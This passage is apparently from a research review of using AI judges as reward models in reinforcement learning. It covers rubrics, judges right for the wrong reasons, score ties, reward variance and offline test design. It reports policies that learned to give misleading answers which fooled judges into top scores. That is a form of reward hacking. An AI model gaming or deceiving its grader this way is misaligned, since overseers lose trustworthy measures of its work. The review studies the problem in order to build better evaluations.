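After seeing what the policy did, the researchers rewrote the prompt to describe this pattern and added rules to the system prompt, which carries a developer's standing instructions. The reference judge still failed to detect it. In one published example, it considered whether the answer was manipulative, concluded that it was not and gave it 9 out of 9. Such rules depend on the judge recognizing manipulation, and the answer misled the judge about whether it was manipulative. The researchers do not report training results without the original rules, so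 those rules may have blocked cruder tactics.

Rubrics helped on fixed data but not in policy training. For each user request, the reference wrote a list of specific criteria, which the direct 14B judge used both while learning to grade and while supplying rewards for policy training. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the reference from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it, the highest figure in the table above. The policies still learned to exploit the judge in much the same way as they had without rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, but it doesn't help if the judge can be misled about whether an answer contains it.

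### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

One possible improvement is to check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which *R-Align* offers as an explanation for why its two similarly accurate judges trained very different policies. In an example from the paper, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points.

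The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, both judges were correct about 74% of the time. But the judge whose policy collapsed gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. The figure was 38% for gpt-oss-120b, the reference in the chat experiment.

Across the judges used for training, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average performance, depending on the benchmark. For the share of cases in which a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of judges, several of which the researchers had trained themselves. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, which left little variation to correlate with performance.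 Accuracy would probably correlate more strongly with performance across a wider range of judges.

The training results are more direct evidence. When the researchers rewarded a 14B judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. They rewarded another version of the judge only when its reasons were also right. A policy trained with rewards from that judge averaged 61.7 across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and chat, compared with 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 53.9 before training.

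### Ties within a rollout group

A judge can also limit a policy's improvement by giving too many attempts the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures this with a tie rate and a uniformity rate. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a rollout group that have equal rewards. If six of eight attempts get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

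Each medical or scientific question came with its own list of criteria. The judge marked each criterion true or false in some runs and rated it from 0 to 10 in others. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and subject. The two measures of accuracy are not strictly comparable, since a rating can be partly right. Even so, choosing the format with the higher accuracy would usually have produced the weaker policy.

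Asking about all the criteria in one call increased ties instead. In the most extreme case, with a small judge and scientific questions, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6% and the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The policy's score on held-out science questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

But more ties do not always mean a worse policy. When gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts on medical questions without writing a critique, the tie rate for one policy rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and 38.8% of groups were uniform. The trained policy scored 0.323 on the held-out medical questions, compared with 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques first. Many of the tied answers may have been equally good, or the remaining groups may have been enough to learn from. The tie figures come from one run per setting.

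Yu's tests of the lander judge show that a more capable model can produce more ties. When asked to score descriptions from 0 to 10, the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gave about half of them a 0 or a 9, and half of the pairs Yu compared were tied. It ordered pairs correctly 55.3% of the time, counting ties as half right, compared with 57.1% for Flash-Lite. When asked to rank the descriptions instead, it tied fewer than 3% of pairs and reached 65.7%, compared with 64.3% for Flash-Lite.

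### Why accuracy does not set the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why the spread of scores matters. Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which affect the size of each policy update. If V is the average variance of the reward across the policy's own answers to a prompt, they prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

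$$V^{-1/3}$$

as V becomes small. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this lower limit on training time ten times as long, even if the ranking stays perfect.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter chat policy, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. One of the training rewards ranked every answer correctly but gave them all similar scores. Over the same number of training steps, it improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate rewards with a wider spread. After one pass through the training data, a reward's variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the set included the reward with similar scores, which the researchers had designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

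Accuracy still matters, because with longer training, policies that learned from the less accurate rewards stopped improving sooner and could get worse. The main experiments used a training method without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so in ordinary GRPO, scores squeezed close together should matter less than exact ties.

Accuracy is a better guide when the judge only selects an answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, regardless of the gaps between its scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, selection improved the answers in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Such gains don't prove that the judge is safe for training. According to *R-Align*, the RewardBench 2 team found that the benchmark's scores tracked best-of-N results closely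 but often failed to predict how well a policy would perform after reinforcement learning.

### What an offline test would need

To predict how well a reward model will work in training, a test would have to use the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on other models' answers. It ranked such answers correctly 76.2% of the time, but its accuracy on the policy's own answers was 58.7%. A second reward model, trained on the policy's answers, was 63.0% accurate on other models' answers and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. A standard benchmark would have scored the first model higher, even though reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers tended to cause reward hacking.

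*RLAnything* (2026) gives an example of such a test for reward models that grade computer-operating agents. The policy attempts each task 16 times, and the paper then measures separately how well a reward model grades single steps and how well it predicts the final result. A stronger model labels the steps, so the test inherits that model's errors.

Testing the lander judge on outputs from the untrained policy would have exposed its trouble with crashes. The chat policies learned to give misleading answers only after hundreds of training steps, so finding those answers also requires testing the judge on outputs from a policy already trained on it, like the copy in the clinical experiment. WebRL, a method for training web-browsing agents, instead keeps updating its reward model during training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, describes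 keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open challenge.

The test should compare attempts at the same task, because group-relative training does. It should also report accuracy and frequency for each kind of pair. The lander test would then have given separate figures for landings, clearly different crashes and nearly tied crashes, instead of 98% for a kind of pair that hardly ever came up. The test should also give separate figures for ties and uniform groups, and report the share of errors that follow a pattern the policy could learn.

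The labels must also come from a source that the policy cannot mislead in the same way as the judge. In the chat experiment, two strong models gave high marks to answers that failed to do what users had asked, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the answers. Having people read even a modest sample would therefore have been more informative than running another automatic benchmark.

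A good result for one policy may not hold for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several chat models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on which policy they were training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its scores against best-of-N selection and trained policies, and reports that these scores predict policy quality better than other benchmarks do. But no published test combines all of these features, so it is unknown how well such a test would predict training results.

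A trial run avoids some of this uncertainty, but it has to be long enough. Yu's runs with the lander judge cost about $5 each, so a developer could train the agent and check the result. In the chat experiment, 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of them for the reasoning judge. The sudden rise in scores came after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a trial would have needed 70 to 100 hours to reach it.
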